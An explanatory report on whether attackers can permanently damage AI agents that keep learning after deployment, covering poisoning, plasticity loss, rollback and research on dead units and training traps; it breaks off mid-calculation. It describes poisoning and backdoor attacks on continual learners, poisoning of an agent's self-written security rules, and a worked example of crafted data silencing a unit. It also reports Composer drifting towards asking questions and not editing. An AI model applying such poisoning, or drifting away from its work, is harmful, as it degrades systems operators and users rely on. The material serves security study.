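# Can attackers permanently damage AI agents that keep learning after deployment?

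## What does it mean to damage an agent that keeps learning, and when is the damage irreversible?

Continual learning is the practice and study of building AI systems that keep learning from a stream of new data instead of training only once. Developers of most AI products train a model, test it, release it, and leave its weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) unchanged until the next version. A minority of systems update their weights, or a store of written notes and rules, during use, based on what they encounter.

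Agents that keep learning after deployment are exposed to an attack that a frozen model does not face. Someone who supplies part of an agent's experience can choose it so that the agent's own updates do the harm. Security researchers use the word "poisoning" for any attack that alters what a system learns from. Poisoning can make a system obey the attacker, and it might also leave the system unable to learn, stuck on a few outputs, or stopped. Whether the harm lasts after the attacker leaves depends on what changes inside the system, what the attacker can access, and what "permanent" means for software that its operator can copy and restore.

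### The learning loop

An example arrives, together with some signal about what the right output was: a label, a reward, a user's correction. The training program measures the error as a single number, the loss, and works out the gradient, which gives for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Then it takes a step:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

After an update, the model processes the next example with the changed weights. *Online Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes a language-model assistant that updates a user's adapter, a small add-on set of weights, after the user corrects an answer. The update formula doesn't distinguish honest corrections from malicious ones, because it computes a gradient from either.

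Other things persist besides the weights. Most training programs also keep optimiser state, usually running averages of past gradients that shape later steps. Many keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience on which the learner trains again. Agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a task over many steps with tools, often keep written memory too. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such agents, describes a loop of perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning. The learning stage may update the agent's policy, value estimates, memory and retrieval indexes. Crafted experience can leave lasting effects in any of these places, and cleaning one does not clean the others.

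### Which systems learn after release

The best-documented large case of an agent that keeps learning after deployment is Composer, the coding model made by the code-editor company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), the company's own account, reports that Cursor can ship a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) as often as every five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, from users' sessions. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights through reinforcement learning (RL, or learning from rewards), evaluates the result and deploys it if nothing has got significantly worse. In a live comparison, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

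The same account shows that live feedback can push a working system towards doing less of its job, even without an attacker. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Training therefore pushed it towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues write that editing rates would have dropped steeply if this had continued unchecked. The operator noticed the drift through monitoring and stopped it with a simple change to the reward function.

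Composer is one of the few deployed agents that keep learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that deployed reinforcement learning agents should never stop learning, but concede that they nearly always do. Developers train an agent, freeze it, and retrain it when its performance drops. The paper gives two exceptions. Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next action, handles over 400 million requests a day and goes through an update cycle every one and a half to two hours. Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders has learned from live outcomes since 2021. Lyft's engineers remarked that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

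At the other end of the scale is the personal agent that one user hosts and trains. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that does this for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. It treats the user's next message, or the next tool result, as feedback on what the agent just did. A second model reads the action and the feedback, votes several times on whether the action was good, bad or neutral, and the majority vote becomes a reward of +1, −1 or 0. If the feedback contains a usable correction ("you should have checked the file first"), the second model also condenses it into a hint, and training moves the agent towards what it would have written with that hint in view. All of this runs in the background while the agent keeps answering. The project's page, *OpenClaw-RL*, reports a personalisation score of 0.76 after only eight updates using both rewards and hints.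 The published results come from simulated users, so they establish that the loop works but provide little evidence of how it fares with real people, including hostile ones.

An outsider can influence a personal agent much more than Composer. One malicious Composer user contributes a tiny share of billions of tokens, and any damage must still get past an evaluation before release. In a personal agent, a few conversations can make up most of the training signal, and some of that signal comes from tool results, which may contain text written by a stranger. This comparison is inferred from the two designs and is not based on a measured vulnerability in either product.

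Industrial systems mostly update in batches. MVTec (2025), a machine-vision company, added a feature to its HALCON software that retrains inspection models from a few images when conditions change, such as the lighting in a factory. MVTec's *Flexible & Efficient Quality Inspection* says the updates can run on the smart camera or sensor itself. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes chains of language models in fields such as finance and healthcare, with each version tuned from the one before. It lists models gradually losing the ability to absorb new knowledge as one of three main challenges, and recommends that operators hold back any release that does worse and keep a rollback ready.

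Some agents' weights never change. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) divides the components around a frozen model into memory, skills (tools and procedures that the model can call) and protocols (rule files and system prompts), all of which can grow while the weights stay fixed. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) treats these components as the part that learns, and its method commits a change only if the change improves current performance without losing too much earlier performance. Without such components, a language model does not learn from use. *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026) starts from the observation that finishing one task does not improve a model's chances on the next similar one. Many products in 2026 still work this way between releases, and an attacker who floods a frozen model with bad input does not change its weights.

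### Forgetting everything and still learning well

Damage to a learner can mean catastrophic forgetting, plasticity loss or collapse. Stability is the ability to keep what one has already learned, and plasticity is the ability to learn new things from new data. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills while a learner picks up new ones. Plasticity loss is a lasting drop in the ability to learn. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if training cannot improve it as effectively as a freshly initialised counterpart. Collapse is a state in which outputs or internal features shrink to a few values, such as when a classifier never predicts some of its classes.

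A network can forget a task completely without losing plasticity. For example, suppose a toy network has a single weight *w* and always outputs *w*. The right answer is 2 for task A and −2 for task B, and each training step moves *w* half of the remaining distance to the right answer. After long training on A, *w* is 2. When training switches to B, *w* goes to 0, then −1, −1.5 and −1.75, so the network now gives nearly the opposite of the right answer for A. Yet it learns B almost as fast as a new network that starts at 0, which reaches each of those values one step earlier. After a thousand such switches, the lag is still one step.

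Suppose instead that after task A each training step moves the weights only a millionth as far. The network would remember A perfectly and get full marks on a test of old tasks, but for practical purposes it would never learn task B.

Researchers make the same distinction in real networks, though it is less clean there. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes forgetting and loss of plasticity as distinct and opposing failures. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) attributes forgetting to new updates that overwrite old representations, and describes plasticity loss as a slower structural change in the network. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) measures plasticity and stability separately in a small language model of 25 million parameters. Plasticity is accuracy on a newly taught procedure, and stability is the amount of memorised information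 left afterwards divided by the amount before. An attack may ruin one of these without affecting the other, so a report that an attack destroyed a model doesn't establish whether the model can still learn.

### What an attacker can touch, and what an attacker knows

Attackers differ first in which part of the learning loop they control. Some control inputs, such as the images a camera captures or the emails an assistant reads. Others control labels because they work for the firm that does the labelling. In reinforcement learning, the most valuable target is the reward. In a conversational system, it is the feedback from which the reward is derived, such as a thumbs-down or an annoyed reply. An attacker who cannot alter any examples may still be able to choose the order in which the agent receives them.

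The timing of an attack can greatly affect how much damage it does. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) trained image classifiers on ten tasks in sequence and replaced the images of one task with those of a later one. Replacing the first task's images with the last task's reduced accuracy on the last task by 60%. The effect was weaker when the two tasks were closer together in the sequence.

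The US standards agency NIST (2025) publishes the usual reference scheme for such attacks. It lists the capabilities an attacker may have, which are control over training data, labels, test inputs, the model itself or its source code, and query access, the ability to send inputs and read the outputs. It also divides a system's life into a training stage, where poisoning happens, and a deployment stage, where the model "is already trained" and an attacker can fool it, slow it down or extract private data. A system that learns in use is still training while deployed. At least some of its queries become training data, so poisoning is possible even for an ordinary user, who has only query access, the weakest capability on NIST's list.

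Attackers also differ in how much they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing, and grey-box attacks fall in between. Researchers run white-box experiments to show the worst case, but few outsiders know that much. Kluss and Bunzel assume that the attacker always knows the system learns continually, has the data for at least one task and knows a label from another. Four of their six attacks also require the model and its learning method, which an attacker might approximate by querying the system and building a copy. They have in mind a malicious employee, an intruder on the database server, an outside firm that does the training, or someone who plants manipulated material where future training will collect it.

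Attacks also differ by goal. NIST separates availability attacks, which aim to make a system useless, from integrity violations, which make it produce what the attacker wants. The standard example of an integrity violation is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on a chosen response. A backdoor attack succeeds only if the system otherwise works normally. *BadGCL* (2026) defines an attack in which the attacker may poison only the first task in a sequence, the trigger must keep working after the attacker has gone, and performance on clean data must stay close to that of an unpoisoned system. A backdoor that survives long training is evidence that early data can have a lasting effect, but not that anyone can cripple the learner, because the attack is designed to preserve normal performance.

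Availability attacks are usually easier to notice than backdoors because people can tell when a system stops working. However, Kluss and Bunzel stress that poison aimed at future learning is hard to detect, because it can target data that the model has not yet seen and that current tests don't include. Some systems also go unchecked as they learn. According to a survey cited in *Online AutoML* (2026), systems that learn from live data streams on devices in the field are especially vulnerable because they lack offline validation checkpoints.

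### Measuring what remains

A drop in accuracy after an attack isn't a reliable measure of the lasting damage the attack caused. Suppose a poisoned classifier has dropped from 90% accuracy to 50%. The attack is over and the classifier is still learning, so it may be back at 90% by the evening. It might also have been about to get worse for ordinary reasons, even without the attack.

A twin answers both points. Start with two identical copies of the learner. One goes through the attack while the other receives clean data for the same number of steps. Then stop the attack and give both copies the same clean data, in the same order, for *K* more steps. Residual damage at horizon *K* is the gap that remains:

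*R*(*K*) = accuracy of the clean twin after *K* clean steps − accuracy of the attacked copy after the same *K* steps

In an invented example, the twin scores 91% and the attacked copy 50% at *K* = 0, so *R*(0) is 41 points. If they score 92% and 91% after a thousand clean steps, the attack caused an outage. If they score 92% and 70% after a thousand steps, and still do after a hundred thousand, clean experience is not repairing the damage. Every experiment ends, so a claim that damage is permanent is always inferred from a curve that has flattened, and a slow recovery can look like no recovery when *K* is small.

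The choice of test matters as much as *K*. If the clean data never return to an old task, accuracy on that task stays low even in a learner with perfect plasticity, like the one-weight network above. Forgetting explains this gap between the attacked copy and its twin. To show harm to plasticity, an experimenter has to train both copies, and ideally a freshly initialised network, on a task neither copy has seen. If the attacked copy does worse on that task than both its twin and the fresh network, it has lost some of its ability to learn.

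Published work seldom measures exactly this. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) comes closest. It poisons one task in a sequence and compares accuracy with clean runs, both right after the poisoned task and at the end of the sequence, separately for tasks before and after the poison. Kluss and Bunzel also compare attacked and unattacked versions, but most of their experiments score the target only one task after the poison. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) compare updated driving software with the version already on the road, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to release an update. Their results also suggest that the usual measure of forgetting can miss a lasting decline, because across 12 runs driving performance fell and stayed down while that measure did not detectably change.

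### Three grades of irreversibility

Strictly speaking, damage to software is never irreversible if a clean copy exists, because the operator can restore it. Whether damage is irreversible therefore depends on the operator's options as well as on the network, and it helps to grade damage by which remedies fail to repair it.

The mildest grade is damage that persists after the attack ends and the agent resumes learning from clean data, with *R*(*K*) staying well above zero through any practical amount of further training. This matters most when no engineer is on hand to intervene, as with a sensor in a field or an agent left running unattended. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) explains that damage can outlast the attack because removing the attacker's perturbation from the input does not undo an update the learner has already made.

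Damage that outlasts a partial reset is worse. A reset returns some or all of the weights to their initial or random values. A partial reset, say of the last few layers, is attractive because it keeps most of what the system has learned, but it fails if the damage is in the layers, optimiser state or replay buffer that the operator left unchanged. A full reset removes any damage stored in the weights, along with everything useful there.

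The most severe damage persists after rollback, the restoring of an earlier checkpoint. Rollback can undo damage to the weights themselves if the operator has a clean checkpoint and knows which one it is, but meeting that condition is not trivial. At Composer's fastest pace, a week of unnoticed poisoning would span more than thirty checkpoints, and going back past all of them would also discard a week of legitimate learning. Even after a rollback to a clean checkpoint, the damage can recur if the crafted examples remain in the replay buffer or the training logs, because the restored learner trains on them again. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that, in pipelines generally, guarding the integrity of checkpoints does not protect the conditions that generate the training experience or the learner that consumes it.

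An agent can also be damaged through its written memory, without any weight updates. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a defence that writes itself a new rule whenever it observes a harmful episode. The attacker never edits the memory directly and only supplies a genuine attack for the defence to learn from. The resulting rule keeps blocking that attack, but it also leads to a persistent loss of availability. Restoring the underlying model would not help, because the damage is in the memory. Someone would have to identify the rule and delete it, and that fix would last only until the system wrote another like it.

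Some damage is irreversible because it involves changes outside the agent, which an operator can't restore from a backup. Behdin and colleagues formally model deployment as a setting where an agent can never return to an earlier history. In one of their examples, a recommendation system that keeps suggesting certain content changes what its users like. Their other examples are shutdowns, irreversible failures, and states from which a user does not come back. An operator can restore a recommender to last month's weights, but it still has to learn from this month's users, who may include the attacker.

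## How do neural networks lose the ability to learn when nobody attacks them?

Ordinary training can cause plasticity loss if it goes on long enough and the data keep changing. Researchers have reproduced this many times, mostly in small networks, but they still disagree about the cause. This matters for attacks because an attacker has to trigger an actual cause of plasticity loss, and an operator has to know where in the system the damage is to repair it.

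### Two thousand small tasks

Psychologists saw hints of plasticity loss in small networks in the early 2000s. Reinforcement learning researchers later found that an agent's early training could harm its later learning, and they named this effect primacy bias. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) provided the foundational demonstration of plasticity loss. A first version appeared in 2023, and *Nature* published a later one in 2024.

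A network learned to tell apart two random classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then another two, and so on for 2,000 tasks. Each task had 1,200 training images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and 200 test images. The network had three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, followed by three ordinary layers. It went through each training set 250 times and kept its weights for the next task, except those in the output layer, which were reset to zero.

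Because the pairs were random, the tasks did not get harder on average. Accuracy still fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network, which cannot build up complex features. Accuracy declined at all three reported step sizes, though the decline began at different times. The largest step size did best on the first two tasks but ended below the linear network. With the smaller ones, accuracy rose at first, then fell until it was barely above the linear network's. Since the output layer was reset for each task, the decline must have come from the layers beneath it.

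L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, substantially reduced the loss of plasticity. Combining it with small random changes to the weights, a method called shrink and perturb, reduced the loss further. Dohare and colleagues also introduced continual backpropagation, which gives new random weights to a small fraction of the least useful units after each example. Networks trained this way kept their plasticity for as long as the experiments ran. Two widely used tools, the Adam optimiser and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse.

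*Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (Nakatsuka and Kubo, 2026) compared a network that had kept learning with a new one on a 500-task version of the problem, using the Adam optimiser. At a step size of 0.001, the old network trailed the new one by 28.2 percentage points late in the sequence. At a tenth of that step size, it lost no plasticity, though its accuracy averaged only 75% over the whole run. Networks that train for a long time therefore don't always lose plasticity, and whether they do depends heavily on settings that the operator chooses.

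### Dead units and lost features

A unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum, called the preactivation, through an activation function. The standard choice is ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. During learning, each incoming weight gets this gradient:

gradient = input on that connection × slope of the activation function × error signal from the layers above

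ReLU's slope is one when a unit's weighted sum is positive and zero when it is negative. If the sum is negative for every input to the network, the unit always outputs zero and the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero, so those weights stop changing no matter how large the network's error is.

Researchers usually count such units with a score that Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, set out as follows:

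score of a unit = average size of its output ÷ average size of output across its layer

A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a small threshold. The dormancy ratio is the share of units that are dormant across all layers except the last. Suppose four units in a layer have average outputs of 3, 3, 1.98 and 0.02. The layer's average is 2, so the last unit's score is 0.02 / 2 = 0.01. With a threshold of 0.01, a quarter of the layer is dormant.

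The score misses some units that cannot learn. A tanh unit, which squashes its sum into the range from −1 to 1, can output a value near 1 for every input. Because this output is large, the unit does not count as dormant. But the tanh curve is flat there, so almost no gradient passes through. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He and Liu, 2025) therefore considers gradients too, and defines a unit as silent only if both its output and its gradient are zero.

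Their experiment also shows damage outlasting a disturbance, which is close to what an attacker would want to achieve. They trained an agent to choose video quality while the network connection switched between high and low bandwidth. Most units that went dormant never became active again. After a switch from high to low bandwidth, the agent did worse than the baseline set under constant low bandwidth. When high bandwidth returned, it did not regain its earlier high-bandwidth performance.

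Units can also stay active and become redundant. The last hidden layer turns each input into a list of numbers, its features. Stack these lists for many inputs into a matrix, and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d measure how far the features spread in each independent direction. The effective rank counts the directions that matter:

effective rank = the smallest *k* for which (σ₁ + … + σ_k) ÷ (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ

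With δ = 0.01, four singular values of 25 each give an effective rank of 4, while values of 98, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give a rank of 2, because the first two account for 99% of the total. The output layer can only take weighted sums of features, so if two inputs have nearly the same features, they get nearly the same output whatever the output weights are. To tell them apart, the network has to change the layers beneath. Klein and colleagues report that rank often falls when reinforcement learning agents fail. They also cite a thorough study in which this link depended on the step size and the activation function, and only a collapse to very low rank reliably indicated a failing agent.

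### Weights that outgrow their updates

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size. If every weight feeding into such a layer doubles, the rescaling cancels the change and the output stays the same. Updates matter less, though. In *SingularClip* (2026), Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand explain that multiplying the weights by *c* divides the gradient by *c*, and give the usual definition:

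effective learning rate = step size ÷ norm of the weights

The norm is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It tends to grow by itself. Scaling the weights does not change the output, so the gradient has no component along the weight vector and every step is at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, such a step makes the vector longer. If the vector starts at length 1 and each step has length 0.1, its length is √2 after 100 steps and about 10 after 10,000. By then, a step of 0.1 turns the vector only a tenth as far as it did at the start.

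Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, counteracts this growth in the weight norm, but it also makes the norm a less reliable sign of the network's health. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) points out that dormant units receive no gradient, so weight decay shrinks their weights unopposed. A low norm can therefore mean that much of the network is dormant.

Optimiser state can also be out of date. Adam tracks a running average *m* of recent gradients and a running average *v* of their squares, and moves each weight by

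step size × *m* ÷ √*v*

Suppose a weight's gradient has settled at 0.01 by the end of a task, then jumps to 1 when the task changes. With Adam's usual settings, *m*, the running average of gradients, adjusts within about ten steps, while *v*, the running average of squared gradients, takes about a thousand. Adam divides by the square root of *v*, which is still too small, so the first step is more than three times the normal length and the twelfth is more than six times. These oversized steps can move weights to values from which they learn badly, and clearing the optimiser's state afterwards does not restore them. Stale averages cannot be the whole explanation, because Dohare and colleagues found severe loss of learning ability with a simpler optimiser that has no *v*.

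### Each explanation has a counterexample

Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, compared four explanations for why networks lose plasticity: shrinking updates, dormant units, falling feature rank and growing weights. They took 1,280 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and repeatedly shuffled the labels, so the network had to learn new answers for the same pictures. They varied only the activation function. Networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative sums, lost plasticity, while networks with tanh and purely linear networks did not.

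None of the four explanations matched this pattern. Updates grew larger in the leaky ReLU network as its learning got worse, and feature rank fell in the tanh network while it still learned well. When Lewandowski and colleagues added a penalty that raised feature rank, the leaky ReLU network still lost plasticity.

Their own explanation is that networks lose plasticity because they lose curvature. A matrix called the Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Moving the weights in a direction without curvature leaves the gradient unchanged. At the start of each new task, they measured the Hessian's effective rank as an estimate of how many directions still had curvature, using the same kind of formula as for features, with a 99% cut-off. Across four benchmarks, this number fell when plasticity fell. Regularisers that preserved plasticity also preserved curvature.

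*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) goes further and calls the loss of curvature a central mechanism behind the other symptoms. It introduces a regulariser that directly targets the Hessian and matches or beats existing methods. That supports the account, but the loss of curvature might still be a better indicator of the problem and not its cause. Lewandowski and colleagues concede that they do not know why networks lose curvature, and they measured an approximation of the Hessian because the full matrix is too large to compute.

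It is also unclear whether dormant units are a main driver of plasticity loss or merely accompany it, according to Klein and colleagues. Newer measurements by Nakatsuka and Kubo count against a simple causal link. Their network lost no plasticity when trained with the small step size, even though 48.6% of the units in its last hidden layer were dead. On a different task, in which each new problem scrambles the pixels of handwritten digits, capping the size of each unit's weights removed the plasticity loss completely, yet 91.3% of the units in the first hidden layer were dead at the end. A network can apparently spare many units, so an attacker who killed half of them would not necessarily stop it from learning.

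### Changing one thing at a time

Correlations will not settle the dispute, so some recent work intervenes on a single suspected cause. Nakatsuka and Kubo did this most directly. They propose that each task change pushes units towards the flat part of their activation function. By the end of a task, the output weights fit its labels closely, so when the labels change, the network's predictions are confidently wrong. The resulting gradients lower the average preactivation. With ReLU, repeated task changes push the units into the region where the slope is zero, and learning slows.

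To test the last link, they replaced the slope of each unit without changing its output. Let φ be the activation function, *z* the unit's preactivation, *z*₀ its value at the moment of the swap, and *o* the distance from *z*₀ to the preactivation the same unit had at another point in training. After the swap, the unit outputs

φ(*z*₀) + φ(*z* + *o*) − φ(*z*₀ + *o*)

At the moment of the swap, *z* equals *z*₀, so the last two terms cancel and the output does not change. But the slope is now φ′(*z*₀ + *o*), which comes from the other point in training. The network has the same weights and makes the same predictions, but it will learn differently.

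In three settings with ten runs each, giving a degraded network its early slopes raised accuracy on the next task by 21 to 76 points. Giving an early network the degraded slopes lowered accuracy by 6 to 68 points. On the ImageNet tasks, restoring the early slopes recovered 15.7 points, a little over half of what the network had lost. On the scrambled digits, restoring them did not help, even though the degraded slopes did harm, so something else was also wrong with those networks.

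Nakatsuka and Kubo also tried repairing a network after the damage. They used a small convolutional network that memorised random labels. When they limited the drift of the units' biases from the start, average accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 49.5% without the limit. Adding the limit only after the network had degraded raised accuracy by 2.9 points on average, and three of ten runs did not improve. They conclude that "blocking is prevention, not cure", but explicitly do not claim that the loss is irreversible.

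If flat slopes are the problem, an activation function that is never flat ought to help. Razavi Rohani, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection*, built one, called AdaLin. It adds a straight line to any activation function φ wherever φ flattens out:

*f*(*x*) = φ(*x*) + α · *x* · *g*(*x*), where *g*(*x*) = cos(π/2 · |φ′(*x*)| ÷ *L*)

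*L* is the steepest slope of φ, and each unit learns its own α. ReLU has slope 1 for positive sums, so *g* is zero and the output is unchanged. For negative sums its slope is 0, so *g* is one and the unit outputs α*x* instead of zero. The experimenters trained networks to memorise new random labels for 1,200 digits, 250 times over. Networks using plain ReLU, tanh or GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) became much worse at learning the labels, but with AdaLin all three kept learning. A purely linear network lost no plasticity on any of five benchmarks, but its accuracy was low throughout because it can only represent simple functions.

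These results come from three runs per condition. They must also be reconciled with Lewandowski and colleagues' leaky ReLU network, which lost plasticity even though its activation function had a nonzero slope everywhere. The slope may have to adapt during training, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this.

Kastner and colleagues intervene on the weight matrices instead. When the error signal travels backwards through a layer, the layer's matrix multiplies the part of the signal in each direction by the corresponding singular value. A direction with a singular value of 0.001 passes only a thousandth of its signal to the layers below. Long training on one kind of data makes some singular values large and leaves others tiny. This is harmless while new errors lie in the directions with large singular values, but when a new task produces errors in the other directions,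 very little of the signal reaches the lower layers.

They tested this on fresh networks with no training history, in which only some singular values were substantial and the rest were a hundred-thousandth as large, with the overall norm held constant. The fewer substantial singular values a network had, the more steps it took to fit a set of digits. Their method, SingularClip, periodically forces all singular values into the range from 1/*c* to *c*. With *c* = 2, it beat six alternatives, two of which control only the largest singular value, on five benchmarks. The results in reinforcement learning were more mixed. When agents made one update per environment step, the unmodified agent did better than both SingularClip and periodic resets. The two interventions became worthwhile when agents made more updates per step.

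The same work includes a theorem on how bad the slowdown gets. In a simplified two-layer linear network, in the worst case for a new task, the time *T* to learn it satisfies

*T* ≳ log(*m* · κ)

where κ is the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest (the smaller ratio of the two layers counts), and *m* depends on what the task requires. Raising κ from a thousand to a million only doubles log κ. This is a lower bound, so learning may take much longer in practice. Still, the theorem describes a slowdown and not a stop. Anyone who claims permanent damage needs a stronger result.

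### Regions that gradient descent cannot leave

*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a stronger result. All possible settings of a network's weights form a space, and training traces a path through it. Joudaki and colleagues define a trap as a region where the gradient at every point lies within the region, so no gradient points outwards. If updates were infinitely small, training that entered such a region would never leave. If the region is also flat, like a plane in ordinary space, this remains true for the finite steps of real training.

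They prove that two familiar conditions create flat traps. One is frozen units, whose slope is zero for every input they encounter. The gradient formula above implies that their incoming weights never change.

The other is cloned units. Take a tiny network with two hidden units:

output = *b*₁ · *f*(*a*₁*x*) + *b*₂ · *f*(*a*₂*x*)

Suppose that *a*₁ = *a*₂ and *b*₁ = *b*₂. The gradients for *a*₁ and *a*₂ are then equal, as are those for *b*₁ and *b*₂, whatever the input and the right answer. Each update changes both units equally, so they remain copies, and the network behaves forever as if it had one unit. The full theorem covers groups of units, and the individual weights between groups may differ as long as certain sums match. It applies to Adam as well as plain gradient descent, provided the optimiser's averages are reset when the cloning begins. In experiments on wide networks built from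 duplicated units, the units stayed duplicates throughout training.

For clones, the result holds for any data. Damage of this kind would be irreversible in a precise sense, because no amount or variety of clean data would free a network caught in this trap if its training procedure stayed the same.

These assumptions are strict, however. The frozen-unit result holds only if the unit's slope is zero on every input it receives, including future ones. A ReLU unit with a bias of −10 is dead as long as its weighted inputs never sum to more than 10, but a single input that brings the sum to 11 gives it a nonzero slope again. Changes in the layers below can have the same effect. Clones must match exactly, because near-copies can drift apart.

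Networks can also escape the trap easily in many cases. In simple networks, one step with random noise a hundredth the size of the gradient was enough to start separating the clones. Dropout works too, because it switches off one copy and not the other, and weight decay can break some of the symmetries. Normalisation layers help keep units from freezing but do not separate perfect clones. In another experiment, error rose and feature rank fell over 2.5 million examples of training with ordinary gradient descent. Both trends reversed when the experimenters switched to continual backpropagation for the next 2.5 million. Vision transformers, a larger kind of image network, left the trap after a small disturbance but did not get far from it.

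Joudaki and colleagues argue that success on the current task leads a network toward such a region. A network that classifies well tends to give all inputs in a class nearly the same features, which makes units redundant. Pressure to tell inputs apart also pushes ReLU units closer to dying, because they separate inputs better when their biases are more negative. Across 40 image tasks, dead and duplicate units increased as accuracy fell, which is consistent with the theory but does not show that exact traps caused the decline. The paper also leaves open whether a network that escapes can ever learn as well as a new one, which matters to an operator who has freed a damaged agent.

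### Do large language models lose plasticity?

Most of this evidence comes from networks thousands of times smaller than the models behind commercial agents. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested whether eight language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters lose the ability to learn. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they copied the model, trained the copy on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly its error fell.

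All eight models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined straight after the first cycle, while an 83-million-parameter model improved until the seventh. The onset followed a power law,

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269

where *P* is the number of parameters and *T* the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline starts. Doubling a model's size multiplies the time to onset by about 1.8. For a billion parameters, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That is an extrapolation to three times the size of the largest model tested, but it fits an independent finding. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports worse results from fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) when pretraining has gone on too long. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, this appeared in billion-parameter models after more than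 2 trillion tokens, and not consistently in seven-billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion.

The decline was small, and differences between languages often obscured it. It was also measured against the same model after one cycle. A model that learns more slowly than it once did may still learn Vietnamese faster than a model with random weights, because knowing eight languages helps with a ninth. These results therefore do not establish plasticity loss by the stricter standard of comparison with a fresh network.

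These experiments rule out some simple explanations. The experimenters cleared the optimiser's state before every block, so stale averages did not cause the decline. Abrupt changes of task were not necessary either. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that the problem shrinks when tasks change gradually. But three of the language models in these experiments declined even on a constant mixture of all eight languages. The usual internal signs tracked the decline no better here than in small networks. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer went dormant. In the 12-million-parameter model, which suffered the most, dormancy did not rise after the fifth cycle while learning kept getting worse. Average weight size fell for a long stretch in one declining model and rose in another that was still improving.

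Training choices also affect how much language models can learn later. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that models pretrained with stronger weight decay gained more from fine-tuning. Some models that performed worse after pretraining performed better after fine-tuning. A developer who picks a model by its score at release may therefore pick one that learns less afterwards.

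The case closest to a deployed agent is reinforcement learning on top of a finished model, which is how Cursor updates Composer. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning barely improves language models that have had too much supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). The gradients are large but produce little effective movement in the weights. Blending the model with its earlier base version, or resetting selected units, restores its ability to learn. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) traces the damage in its language models to the attention layers, which determine which earlier words the model draws on. These layers grew more rigid during long training on other data, and resetting only their weights restored the ability to learn in all five runs.

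## Which causes of plasticity loss can be set off through data alone?

The known causes of plasticity loss work through gradients, which depend on the data. An attacker who only supplies experience might therefore be able to trigger them, even though they cannot change the step size, the activation function or any other setting. The table matches each thing such an attacker might control with the mechanism it would affect.

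| What the attacker controls | What it would act on | How far researchers have tested the link |
|---|---|---|
| Size of inputs | Gradients large enough to push units into the flat part of their activation function | Arithmetic only |
| Size of targets or rewards | Features dominated by a single direction | Experiments without an attacker |
| Repetition of narrow experience | Overfitting that later data do not undo | Experiments without an attacker |
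| Timing | Features that form early or not at all | Experiments without an attacker |
| Speed of change | Large errors after each switch, and dead units | Experiments without an attacker |
| Choice and order of examples | Dead units | One attack, which did not count dead units |

### One extreme example can silence a unit

Suppose a ReLU unit receives two inputs, each between 0 and 1. Both weights are 0.5, the bias is 0, and a fixed output weight of 1 passes the result on unchanged. The step size is 0.1 and the loss is half the squared error. An attacker supplies the input (1, 1) with a target of −50:

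output = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1

error = 1 − (−50) = 51

gradient for each weight and for the bias = 51

new weights = 0.5 − 0.1 × 51 = −4.6

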